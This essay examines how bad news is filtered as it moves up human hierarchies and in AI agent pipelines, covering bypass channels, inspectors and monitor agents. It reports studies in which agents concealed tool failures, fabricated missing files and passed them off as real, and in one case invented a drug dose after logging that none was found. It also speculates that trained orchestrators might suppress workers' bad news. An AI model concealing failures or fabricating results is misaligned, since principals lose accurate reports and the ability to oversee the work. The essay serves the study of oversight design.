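# Bypass Channels, Devil's Advocacy and Raw-Data Access as Remedies for Filtered Reporting

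## How bad news is lost on its way up

Filtered reporting occurs when information is lost, softened or slanted as it passes up a hierarchy, from the people who do the work to the people who decide. Researchers on organisations also call it upward distortion. It can affect any information, but it most affects bad news, such as a failed test, a cost overrun or a policy that hurts the families it should help. Economists, psychologists and students of public administration have written about the problem for decades, and governments, armies and companies have tried to counter it with measures such as inspectors, red teams and formal channels for dissent. More recently, the same problem has appeared in systems where AI agents carry out a task and a person reads only their summary.

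A hierarchy is meant to filter some information. A minister cannot read everything that ten thousand officials know, and trying would leave her no time to make decisions. But the people who do the filtering have interests of their own, and even those who do it honestly leave out things she would have wanted to see.

### Why subordinates soften or omit

The classic account is *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964), in which the economist Anthony Downs assumes that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. In a bureau, as he defines it, most members live on their salaries, superiors promote them on assessed performance, and no outside market prices what they produce. Together these conditions discourage candour, because an official's promotion depends on the same person who reads his reports, and that person has no profit figure to check them against.

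Downs sorts officials into five types by what they want. Only two are selfish in the ordinary sense: climbers, who want power, income and prestige, and conservers, who want to keep what they have and dislike change. Zealots serve one narrow policy, advocates serve an organisation, and statesmen serve society at large, though all three also want influence for its own sake. We can infer from these motives what bad news officials will leave out. A climber will leave out a failure that would cost him a promotion, a conserver will leave out anything that would force a reorganisation, and a zealot will leave out evidence against his programme.

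Subordinates' wish to please also distorts what reaches the top. Downs held that officials at the top of a tall hierarchy get a picture that is too optimistic and skewed towards what they already believe and want. He added that senior officials prize personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates, because every senior official has to do things that would embarrass him if they became public. If he is right, senior officials choose the people who report directly to them partly for their discretion.

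Bad news can also be lost when officials honestly shorten messages, without trying to hide anything. Downs (1967) developed the theory in *Inside Bureaucracy*, and the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) reproduces two of his relevant propositions. The longer the average message, the fewer people an official can hear from, so somebody has to shorten the messages. When many officials in a row each shorten a message a little, the final version differs greatly from the original. For example, an engineer might write that a seal held in nine trials out of ten and that nobody knows why the tenth failed. Her manager writes that the seal held in most trials, and his director writes that seal tests were satisfactory. Each could defend what they wrote, but the director's report omits the fact that mattered, the unexplained failure.

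### Why the losses add up

Downs's central claim about levels is that, under many common conditions, distortions accumulate as a message moves up. If officials made random mistakes, some would cancel out. But when officials at every level have the same reason to leave out the same kind of information, their omissions all skew the message in the same direction.

Suppose a warning must pass through four layers, and each layer independently passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The top therefore misses about 59 warnings in every hundred, even though nobody in the chain behaves badly. For nine warnings in ten to reach the top, each layer would have to forward more than 97 per cent.

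The economist Gordon Tullock called this effect "whispering down the lane". Econlib quotes him as holding that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. In the example above, the exponential quantity is instead the surviving share, which shrinks by a fifth at every step. Four layers is also not a large number. *People on People on People*, a Volcker Alliance issue paper on the American federal government, counts seventeen layers of political appointees in the cabinet departments that John F. Kennedy took over in 1961, and describes a slow thickening since then. Few warnings have to pass through all of these layers.

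The figure of 41 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, because real layers are not independent. Officials in the same department tend to share a view of what counts as important. A warning that fits this view will pass every layer easily, while one that does not will probably be stopped at the first. If the first layer softens a warning, the second also has less reason to send it on.

Downs concluded from this that the top needs redundant channels and devices that bypass the middle of the hierarchy, even though they look wasteful. They let the top check how much the official channels distort information. If a direct line keeps bringing news that the official reports lack, the top learns something about how complete those reports are in general. A more obvious argument for a second route is that it gives a warning another chance to arrive. Adding a direct line that works with probability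 0.8 to the four-layer chain raises the chance that the warning arrives by at least one route from 41 to 88 per cent.

Both arguments hold only if the second route fails independently of the first. A direct line that ends at the same loyal deputy's desk adds very little. Extra channels also have a drawback, since one of Downs's half-joking laws is that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

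Downs presented these claims in 1964 as a list of hypotheses, without data. He said he had cut the explanatory material to meet a word limit. The claim about levels in particular needed testing.

### An experiment with one superior or two

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz set out a respectable argument that more superiors should mean more gets passed up, not less. If a middle manager knows that someone above will check her judgement, she can be more willing to send up doubtful cases, because her superior can still stop a bad idea, while an idea she wrongly rejects is gone for good.

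In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) tested the two views against each other. Sixty students at a European university played an employee with either one or two superiors. In each of 40 rounds, a participant saw ten ideas, half of them worth pursuing, and a range containing each idea's true quality. Participants could spend an allowance on narrowing the ranges and keep whatever was left. The allowance was enough to learn the exact quality of six ideas. They then chose which ideas to send up. A computer played the superiors, who re-examined every idea from scratch. All the players shared a profit, which fell whenever the organisation adopted a bad idea or lost a good one.

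Everyone played this same game for the first 20 rounds. After that, one group continued as before, a second paid a fine of 400 units for each bad idea it sent up, and a third paid a fee of 200 units for every idea it sent up, good or bad. The fine represented the fear of looking foolish in front of a boss. The fee represented lack of control, the experience of putting effort into a proposal and answering questions about it while others decide whether to accept it.

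In the unchanged game, a second superior made no reliable difference. Compared with that group, a second superior reduced the number of ideas sent up by about 0.24 a round among participants who faced fines (only weakly significant) and by 2.15 a round among those who paid the fee. So people held back much more when speaking up was tiresome than when they had reason to fear it.

That ranking calls for some caution because Reitzig and Maciejovsky set the fines and fees so that holding back would pay in the taller hierarchy. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to such deterrents, but not how strong those deterrents are in a real office. The comparison between the fines and the fee is also uneven, because participants could avoid most of the fines by checking quality first but could not avoid the fee by taking care.

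Their field data are more persuasive on whether hierarchy reduces what managers send up. A European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees ran an ideas scheme from 2006 to 2008, in which middle managers decided which suggestions to forward to corporate superiors. Across 9,765 ideas, managers in the more hierarchical divisions forwarded fewer. One additional manager at the second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 per cent fewer ideas forwarded. The effect disappeared when the same managers judged whether an idea would suit their own local business, a decision that no superior rechecked. The company had only three main divisions, so something else about the more hierarchical ones could still explain part of the gap.

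All of this concerns ideas, and an idea for better packaging embarrasses nobody. Reporting a failure is just as much trouble for the sender and also carries considerable personal risk, so one would expect layers of management to hold back bad news at least as strongly, but the study did not test that. Reitzig and Maciejovsky could cite little direct evidence on hierarchy and silence. In one survey they cited, of 40 employees, about a fifth of the cases of silence had to do with hierarchical structure.

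Not every softened report does damage. Fang, Kim and Milliken (2014), in *When bad news is sugarcoated*, modelled an organisation whose members sometimes misreport poor performance and pick up the habit from one another. In the model, organisations with a lot of distortion tended to do badly, but a low rate of sugarcoating was, under some conditions, less harmful than earlier writers had supposed. An organisation that spends heavily to eliminate it entirely may be wasting money.

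### A stomach ache that became a memo

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how bad news is lost in a real hierarchy. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If parents had not paid their required share of childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026), in *Overlooking the obvious?*, traced the warnings through the transcripts of 35 parliamentary hearings.

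The officials who handled complaints could see what was happening to families, and they objected. In 2014 some of them wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contribution. They discussed the proposal with the Ministry of Social Affairs, which had written the law, but the law stayed unchanged. The minister said he never heard about the talks. Concerns from the tax authority could enter the ministry only at its fourth level, and at each level an official decided whether the matter was important enough to go further. Tax officials had spoken of a "tummy ache" over what they were doing, but the policy memos sent upwards used neutral language. A state secretary later testified that no memo mentioning a tummy ache had reached his level.

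The claim that nobody told the ministers rests on their own testimony to an inquiry, where they had an interest in saying so. Van der Heijden and Kuipers also chose a case of obvious failure, so their study can explain how warnings fade but not how often this happens. Their explanation is still instructive because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The ministry's goal was to fight fraud and the tax authority saw its job as merely carrying out the law, so a memo about distressed parents didn't fit the role of either.

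### The same chain with AI agents in it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to open files, search the web or run code. In a common arrangement, a person, called the principal, gives a task to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work among worker agents. The surrounding software keeps a transcript of each worker's messages, tool calls and results, step by step. When a worker stops, it writes a final report. The orchestrator merges these reports into its own final report, which is often all the principal reads.

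This hierarchy has two layers below the person who decides. Unlike the Dutch ministry, where the tummy ache was recorded only if somebody chose to write it down, it keeps a full record of a worker agent's failures in the transcript. Failures left out of the report are still in writing, but they go unread.

The pipeline's version of filtered reporting is therefore easy to state. Someone who read only the final report would conclude that the task had succeeded, and someone who read the transcript would conclude that it had failed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, turned this into a formal definition. Let g be the goal, τ the transcript and R the final report, and let Φ be a judgement of success that takes the value 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agentic upward deception occurs when

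Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since Φ has only two values, the inequality holds only when the task counts as a success according to the report and a failure according to the transcript. The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers both an agent that hides an error and one that misunderstands it. It does not cover a report that makes a serious problem sound small when the task more or less succeeded.

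Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and designed each to go wrong for a mundane reason. The instructions did not pressure the agent to lie. The experiments covered the simplest hierarchy, one agent and one user, and a judge model checked whether the agent's answer disclosed the problem. The table gives the share of cases in which it did not.

| What went wrong | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
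|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file did not work | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent answered from a similarly named decoy beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| The agent had no tool for the download it had to make | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

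In the two download tasks, some agents went further: they wrote the missing document, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the real one. On average, this happened in 22 per cent of cases where the tool was missing and 45 per cent where the file did not exist. The standard was lenient, since any hint that the file was synthetic counted as honesty.

The eleven models, among them GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates do not describe the agents now in use. The rates also cover only tasks in which something had already gone wrong, so they do not measure how often an ordinary task ends in a false report. GPT-5 had the best result in the table, with no undisclosed failures when the file did not exist, but it was also the judge. Guo and colleagues credit the result to OpenAI's specific training against deception,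 which may well be right, although GPT-5 concealed the failure in 62.5 per cent of the broken-tool cases.

In one transcript, an agent searched a document for the dose of a drug and logged that it had found none. A few lines later, it gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation.

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents, which have no careers to protect, conceal failures because training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and because a tool failure reaches them as a line of text that they can treat as a minor glitch. The first cause looks much like the wish to please. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but a follow-up with three of the models is consistent with both. When the researchers stopped requiring an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, concealment in the two reading tasks fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent in one model, from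 95 to 72.5 in another and from 87.5 to 52.5 in the third. A format with no option for reporting that a file could not be opened encourages guessing, in people as well as agents.

Explicitly telling the agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal also helped. The rates at which they concealed failures fell from 64 to 25 per cent, from 83 to 50 and from 78 to 30. Guo and colleagues call such reductions limited, which seems a little harsh for a sentence or two of instruction, though even the lowest remaining rate is too high for reliable reporting.

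### Five different faults

When a principal receives a cheerful report about a failing project, any of five faults may be responsible, and they call for different repairs. The other case that van der Heijden and Kuipers studied helps to distinguish these faults. The Dutch state, with Shell and Exxon as partners, extracted natural gas in the province of Groningen for decades and caused more than 1,600 earthquakes.

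1. The worker omits. Whoever is closest to the event knows of the failure and leaves it out. The state's own representatives in the gas partnership did not think it their role to share what they learned there with outsiders. The agent that invented a dose belongs here as well.

2. The middle layer softens. The worker reports the problem, and someone further up trims it or tones it down, as happened to the tax officials' unease. An orchestrator that merges ten reports into one can lose a warning in the same way.

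3. The evidence is misread. The facts arrive and people draw the wrong conclusion from them. After the Dutch ombudsman and an internal investigation had both found that the tax authority wronged parents, policymakers took the affair for an isolated incident and went on reclaiming.

4. The evidence was never collected. In 1993 an advisory committee reported that gas extraction could cause earthquakes. Its forecast that they would be mild rested on few observations, and officials saw no reason to investigate further. An agent pipeline has this fault when no worker ran the test that would have exposed the error.

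5. The top does not listen. After a strong earthquake in 2012 the head of the state mining inspectorate warned the ministry that extraction should stop as quickly and completely as possible. The minister commissioned more research, and in the next two years extraction went up.

Misreading evidence and omitting it are not always easy to tell apart. An agent that mistakes a failed download for a passing glitch may write the same final report as one that recognizes the failure but doesn't mention it. A clearer error message might prevent the first agent's mistake without changing what the second agent reports.

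The remedies divide along similar lines. A bypass channel is any route to the top that avoids the layers in between, and it works mainly against the softening of reports in those layers. Its most common form is skip-level reporting, in which a subordinate speaks directly to someone above the immediate superior. An inspector stands outside the chain, with a right of access and a separate line to the top, and can find what a worker left out. Among AI agents, a monitor agent, a separate model that does not answer to the orchestrator, can fill this role. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, which is meant to counter misreading. A red team acts as the organisation's adversary and so produces evidence that nobody had collected. A dissent channel carries a disagreement to senior officials and obliges them to answer it, which is meant for cases where leaders do not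 listen. Leaders can also go to the raw data, the records made at or near the event before anyone summarised them. In an agent pipeline, that means the transcript, together with telemetry, the measurements that the surrounding system records automatically and the agent does not write.

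## Reporting past the immediate superior

Skip-level reporting takes a few common forms. Under an open-door policy, a senior manager invites anyone below her to bring concerns directly to her. In a scheduled skip-level meeting, she calls in her managers' subordinates, usually without the managers present. A subordinate can also send a written report to the boss and a copy to the boss's boss.

The forms differ in whether the employee has to take the first step. An employee who uses an open door policy chooses to do so, and his manager may draw conclusions from that choice. A scheduled meeting spares him the choice because the whole team attends, though he must still decide what to bring up. A routine copy requires no decision and keeps the writer's own words. In the example of the seal, the director would have read that one trial in ten failed and that nobody knew why.

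All of these channels repair only the losses in the layers they skip. If the engineer leaves out the failed trial, it will be missing from her copy too. In a tall hierarchy, a message that skips one layer must still pass through the others. In the earlier example of a four-layer chain, skipping the first layer raises a message's chance of arriving from 41 to 51 per cent, because three layers remain.

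Even so, a copy costs almost nothing, and one might expect every organisation to encourage the practice. Many discourage it.

### The case for a closed channel

The usual explanation for why organizations restrict reporting past the immediate superior is that senior people have too little time. Friebel and Raith (2001) offered a different explanation in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*. A subordinate who can talk to the top may be able to take her manager's job, so a manager who fears this has a reason to hire incompetent people.

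Their model has a principal, a manager and a worker. The manager and the worker are each either good or bad at their jobs. The manager learns which he is as soon as he starts, but the principal does not. He then recruits and trains the worker, and in doing so chooses α, the probability that she turns out to be good. This costs him

C(α) = k0α² + k1(1−α)².

The first term is the effort of finding and training a good worker. The second is the trouble of getting a bad one past the principal, so k1 measures how closely the principal watches his hiring. If he cared only about these two terms, he would minimize their sum by choosing α = k1/(k0 + k1).

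The manager and worker then work on a project, and the principal sees whether it succeeds. If the worker is good and the manager bad, the worker tries to show the principal this with evidence that she can withhold but cannot forge. Her message arrives with probability φ, which represents how open the channel is, from a strict chain of command (φ = 0) to a fully open door (φ = 1). If the message arrives, the principal fires the manager and promotes the worker. If no message arrives, the principal keeps the manager after a success and replaces him after a failure.

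A good worker therefore protects a bad manager from failure but exposes him to replacement. Let q_bg be the probability that his project succeeds with a good worker, and q_bb the probability that it succeeds with a bad one. He keeps his job with probability (1−φ)q_bg in the first case and q_bb in the second. Once φ exceeds 1 − q_bb/q_bg, he is safer with a bad worker, and he will go to some trouble to get one. His best choice is

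α_b = [2k1 + δ(r_M − r_W)((1−φ)q_bg − q_bb)] / [2(k0 + k1)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here r_M − r_W is the pay he loses if the principal fires him, and δ is the weight of the future relative to the present.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens as the bypass channel opens: q_bg = 0.4, q_bb = 0.2, k0 = 0.3, k1 = 0.1 and δ(r_M − r_W) = 1.

| Openness φ | Bad manager keeps his job with a good worker | Bad manager keeps his job with a bad worker | Chance that his worker is good | Chance that a good worker exposes him |
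|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 20% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The last column rises and then falls. When the bypass channel is fully open, bad managers have no subordinates who could expose them, so the principal learns as little as she would with the channel closed, and her staff is worse.

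The most profitable φ can be zero, one or something in between, depending on the parameters, so full openness is not always as bad as it looks with these numbers. Friebel and Raith proved that a fully open channel can be best only if at least one of three conditions holds: the principal has some control over the manager's hiring (k1 > 0), future output matters more than present output (δ > 1), or openness brings some benefit (of size ω) other than unmasking bad managers. The best level of openness rises with k1 and ω, and falls as the pay gap between manager and worker widens.

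They also considered other ways to stop managers from hiring badly. The principal can promise severance pay to a manager who loses his job although his project succeeded. If the payment equals what he loses, he has no reason to fear a good worker and an open channel is best, but this is worthwhile for the principal only if the pay gap is small. A central personnel department can take over hiring, but it knows less about the work, and the manager still influences his subordinates' careers afterwards. A job guarantee works for professors, whose tenure lets them hire brilliant juniors without fear, but it also protects a manager whose projects fail. Promotion by seniority removes the threat, but less able people get promoted. A rule that nobody may take over her own boss's job helps less, because the principal can still fire the boss. Rotating workers among managers has an uncertain effect,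 because each manager then bears only part of the good and bad consequences of his hiring.

The evidence behind the model is thin. Friebel and Raith did not test their predictions on data from firms. They quoted management writers who warn that bypassed managers become resentful, and cited a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 per cent let employees appraise their superiors. Both fit the theory, but firms could dislike such appraisals for many reasons. The model also lets a worker report only that she is better than her boss. A report that a seal failed one trial in ten belongs under ω, the other benefits of openness, and where a lost warning can kill people, ω may well outweigh any damage to hiring. Such organisations would probably do better to let workers report past their bosses and to watch how managers hire.

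### Fear and futility

A channel for reporting past the immediate superior helps only if employees use it. For *Speaking up to higher-ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews in two manufacturing and two research units of a multinational high-technology company. Staff in these units differed markedly in how free they felt to speak. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they pointed to leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as to their immediate bosses.

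Employees' reasons for staying silent differed by the leader's level. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, reports that employees mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear when they talked about immediate bosses, whom they expected to be unable to do anything. With more senior leaders, fear outweighed futility, and employees who did expect speaking up to be futile thought the leader would not care. Going over a boss's head can therefore bring a concern to someone with more power to act, but fear may keep employees from raising it.

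Much of this fear had little to do with how particular leaders behaved. Employees deferred to rank out of long habit, so a senior manager who is as approachable as a good supervisor will still hear less from them.

The same summary also reports that the more leaders rely on hotlines, ombudsmen, open-door policies and scripted skip-level meetings, the less safe employees may feel, because creating special channels for speaking up implies that doing so is dangerous. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" The explanation is plausible, but interviews at one company cannot show which came first, since a company whose staff are already frightened has more reason to set up a hotline. Detert and Treviño presented their conclusions as propositions for later research to test.

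Their interviews suggest how to make a bypass less alarming. Senior leaders met people far below them mostly during ordinary work, when they needed information or had a problem to solve. A copy that goes up every week, whatever it contains, resembles ordinary work more than a hotline does. It should also go to someone who can act on it. A unit's willingness to speak depended most on the leaders who could resolve its main uncertainties: plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research.

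### Three requests for a photograph

NASA engineers went around the usual reporting route in January 2003, and it did not help them. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who studied the launch film the next day could see that the piece was large, but not what damage it had done. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

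Three people made requests within five days. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance whose employees were worried, telephoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, e-mailed a superior in his own engineering directorate. During a flight, such a request was supposed to go to the Mission Management Team through the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support. Rocha's colleagues avoided that route largely because the managers along it had taken so little part in their work.

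Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, and on 22 January the military began looking for ways to take the pictures. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. She asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they knew of none, but she did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. A NASA liaison officer later asked the military to make sure that future requests came through official channels.

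Rocha's team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, which Ham later said she had never known about. A contractor manager had told the team that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures, but the engineers could hardly prove this without the pictures. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He explained afterwards that he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the matter through her directorate. He declined because the same managers would still have to agree. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

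The bypass worked in that the requests got past the engineers' immediate superiors. But the people who received them could only start the process, and Ham, who could stop it, wanted to know who was asking. The three apparent channels all ended with Ham. Going around the usual route also made the request look less serious, because shuttle managers took a message from the engineering directorate as a technical wish rather than an operational need. Formal dissent channels try to prevent this by giving the sender a recognised route.

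The official route might not have saved the crew either. Managers already believed that foam could not endanger a shuttle, and according to notes from the time, Ham also reasoned that nothing could be done even if pictures showed damage. Bypass channels do not correct these failures to interpret evidence and to listen.

Information was lost in a more ordinary way on 24 January, and a copy might have helped. Rocha's team briefed the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room and stressed how uncertain its results were. An hour later he summarised the briefing aloud to Ham's team, without the engineers' charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but the discussion settled on the conclusion that the flight was safe, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. The charts would have preserved more of the analysis, but not all of the doubt, because the engineers had laid them out in a way that played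 it down.

### A worker agent's report beside the summary

A pipeline of AI agents can also use a routine copy, with the software delivering each worker agent's final report to the principal word for word, next to the orchestrator's summary. Because delivery is automatic, no worker has to decide to bypass the orchestrator, and the orchestrator can't shorten the report. But the copy doesn't correct errors in the report itself, so the agent that invented a drug dose would have sent the principal the same invented dose.

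The value of such a copy depends on how much information an orchestrator loses. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with RI-Bench, a benchmark that places an AI agent in the senior role of three real institutions. The researchers prepared the material the agent receives from its subordinates in advance, so that they could change one feature at a time. Eight models went through 12,392 episodes in all. The agent had a role title and a task in every episode, and in half of them it also had a short list of the role's duties.

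The parliamentary task comes closest to an orchestrator's daily work. The agent chaired a British select committee, read the written evidence from a real inquiry and wrote the report. The researchers had rewritten a central claim from each of two opposing witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a provisional result. When the agent had only its role title, it omitted both limitations from 47 per cent of the rewritten claims it cited. The reports left out more than half of the rewritten claims, though a chair can have good reasons to leave a claim out.

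The 47 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. A judge model did the scoring. When three people labelled a sample, their majority gave the same rate, but their individual rates ranged from 14 to 85 per cent. People evidently disagree about when a limitation has survived a paraphrase. Comparisons between models are safer to rely on than the absolute rate.

Xie and colleagues tested whether senior agents weigh arguments or follow the majority, using 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. For each paper, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it. The agents could also read the whole paper. Agents given only a role title sided with the vague majority in 48 per cent of cases.

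Some of that was honest disagreement, since agents that saw only the paper departed from the conference's decision 31 per cent of the time. The reviews added about 17 percentage points to that rate, but they added nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the reviews' numerical scores made little difference, which suggests that the agents were responding to the position the reviews took. When two vague reviews faced two detailed ones, the agents tended to side with the detailed ones. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, they followed a vague majority of two to one in 28 per cent of cases and a majority of four to one in 62 per cent.

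This task also had a second tier, in which one agent acted as area chair and recommended a decision, and another acted as program chair and made it. The program chair agreed with the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. This need not have been deference, since both agents had read the same paper and reviews. Either way, the figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a faulty summary by placing another agent above the first.

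The agents did far better with plain errors of fact. In 120 United States Supreme Court cases, the researchers planted a false procedural fact, usually about what the lower court had decided, in one side's arguments and left the official record correct. The agent then wrote the ruling. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9 per cent, repeated the error as true, though the models may have remembered some of these cases instead of checking the record. They also tended to leave the error out without comment. When the agents were given only a role title, 9 per cent of their rulings openly corrected it, so someone who read only the ruling would rarely have learned that a lawyer had misstated the facts.

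The table compares the failure rates with and without the list of duties. The ranges run from the best model to the worst.

| Failure | Role title only | Duties stated |
|---|---|---|
| A cited claim lost both its limitations | 47% (20% to 65%) | 33% (20% to 61%) |
| The decision followed the vague majority | 48% (20% to 71%) | 28% (19% to 36%) |
| The ruling repeated the planted error | about 3% (0% to 7%) | about 3% (0% to 7%) |

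Stating the duties in the prompt helped most where agents had been siding with the majority just because it was the majority. They now followed a vague majority no more often than their own reading of the paper would explain. They also corrected the lawyers' errors more openly, in 25 per cent of rulings. But the instruction to think independently also made agents less likely to follow the majority even when it was detailed and agreed with the conference's decision. They did so 91 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. Among claims that an agent cited under both prompts, agents given the duties restored limitations to 139 and dropped them from 51. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, dropped limitations as often as before.

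A more capable model does not reliably make a better middle manager. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent index of general capability but last on the combined score when given only a role title. But Claude Opus 5 came first on both, and eight models are too few to establish much.

These results are a reason for the principal to read the copy together with the summary. The copy would have kept every limitation that the parliamentary reports lost, because the witnesses had written them down, but it would also have included all the false facts that the agents kept out of 97 rulings in 100. Xie and colleagues did not test a verbatim copy, so their work doesn't show whether a person given three vague reports and one careful one would choose better than the agents did. They also had no comparison without a hierarchy, so the failures may come from summarising in general and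 not from being in charge.

### Which version to copy

A manager can change a report by sending it back to its author before passing it on. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, examined this with teams of five agents that wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops. For each laptop, one report came from a hierarchical team, whose manager agent could reject work and order up to two revisions, and another came from a flat team, whose manager could only comment. Both teams used the same models, tools, data and worker instructions.

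A panel of five AI judges slightly preferred the flat teams' reports, scoring them 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.62 for the hierarchical teams'. The judges also rated the flat teams' reports somewhat clearer, although that result depended on which judges were on the panel. The hierarchical teams processed 51.5 per cent more text. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and chose the flat team's in 21 of the 39 verdicts that were not ties, hardly more than chance.

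The change in wording is more informative and does not depend on anyone's taste. The hierarchical teams' reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than the flat teams' reports, at about the same length. Their first drafts had contained as much hedging as the flat teams' reports, so the rest was added during revision. When told to improve its work, the writer agent typically kept 88 per cent of the previous draft's text, and its changes made the report sound less certain.

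Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager agent should be able to order revisions only when it can verify something. That seems sensible, but their experiment gives it little direct support. They could check only whether the reports stated the laptops' specifications correctly, and both kinds of team did this almost perfectly, so a manager had little to fix.

The experiment tested a manager's power to send work back, not a reporting channel, but it helps show what a verbatim copy should contain. In RI-Bench, senior agents removed doubts that their subordinates had expressed. In this experiment, pressure from the manager added doubts that the writer may not have had, although a count of hedging words cannot separate real uncertainty from evasion. The principal cannot judge a worker's confidence from the final text in either case, so the copy should be the report as the worker first submitted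 it, before the orchestrator commented.

### Workers without careers

Most objections to skip-level reporting in human organizations assume that managers and workers have careers. An orchestrator draws no salary and no worker agent is competing for its job, so the pay gap r_M − r_W in Friebel and Raith's formula is zero. The term containing φ then disappears, and opening the channel no longer affects whom the manager hires. Retaliation is also not an obstacle when a worker agent stops existing at the end of its task.

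Deference is harder to get rid of. In the laptop experiment, the writer agent had no career to protect and would have faced no penalty for ignoring its manager, but it still softened its claims when the manager objected. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for complying with criticism. The behavior looks similar to the habit of deferring to rank that Detert and Treviño found in people.

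The principal also has limited attention. Someone who receives ten full reports with every summary will soon stop opening them. The copy can be shorter if each worker has to fill in a field for what failed and what remains uncertain, and the software passes on that field unchanged. If the orchestrator chooses the extracts instead, the principal is again relying on the orchestrator's summary.

A more serious difficulty is that the orchestrator decides which workers to start and what to tell them, so it can make the copy useless without intending to hide anything. If it asks for a one-line answer, the worker has no room to mention a failed download, as with the fixed formats in Guo and colleagues' experiment, and the copy omits the failure too.

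Training could also give orchestrators a motive to keep trouble out of workers' reports. Suppose developers train an orchestrator on how satisfied the principal is with the result, and the principal reads the workers' reports before giving a rating. The orchestrator would then get higher ratings with workers that report no trouble, and training could teach it to choose and instruct workers accordingly. It would resemble Friebel and Raith's bad manager, with a training reward in place of a salary. Neither RI-Bench nor the laptop experiment looked for this behaviour, because the researchers wrote the subordinates' material for RI-Bench and fixed the workers' instructions in the laptop experiment.

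If it did occur, the model's remedy would be to raise k1 by watching the hiring more closely. This is much easier with agents than with people, because the orchestrator's instructions to its workers are already in the transcript. The software can show them to the principal next to each report, and developers can put the request to disclose failures where the orchestrator cannot remove it. The software should also list every worker that the orchestrator started. Otherwise the orchestrator could reject one report, run the task again and pass on only the second answer.

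## Independent inspectors and monitor agents

A copy of a report shows the principal what the worker wrote, but not what the worker left out. To find the omissions, an inspector has to look at the work itself. How well she can do this depends on who appoints and removes her, who pays for her office, what she may see without asking permission, who receives her findings and who has to answer them. A weakness in one of these arrangements can undo the others. For example, an inspector with the right to open any file may not use it if she would lose her post for doing so.

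### The American inspector general

In the United States, the Inspector General Act of 1978 governs how inspectors general are appointed and removed. In the large departments, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent and is supposed to choose for integrity and professional skill, without regard to party. Only the president can remove these inspectors. In many smaller agencies, the head of the agency appoints the inspector, which protects the inspector's independence less.

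An inspector general works inside the department under the general supervision of its head, but the head may not normally stop her from starting or finishing an investigation. Her office has its own line in the budget, and the president has to show Congress how much she asked for, so any attempt to underfund the office is public. She is entitled to the department's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors.

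An inspector general reports twice a year to the head of the department, who must forward the report to Congress within 30 days, or within seven days for an especially serious problem. By law, the head may attach comments but may not change the text, so Congress receives the original findings along with any objections from the department.

The Act's greatest weakness is that departments don't have to follow an inspector general's recommendations. If a department ignores them, the inspector general can only tell Congress. Inspectors can uncover information that workers omit or middle layers soften, but they cannot make leaders listen, as in the Dutch childcare and gas cases.

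### Inspectors in the armed forces

The Defense Department has an inspector general under the same Act, with a large exception that lets the secretary of defense halt an inquiry touching matters such as operational plans or intelligence. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress.

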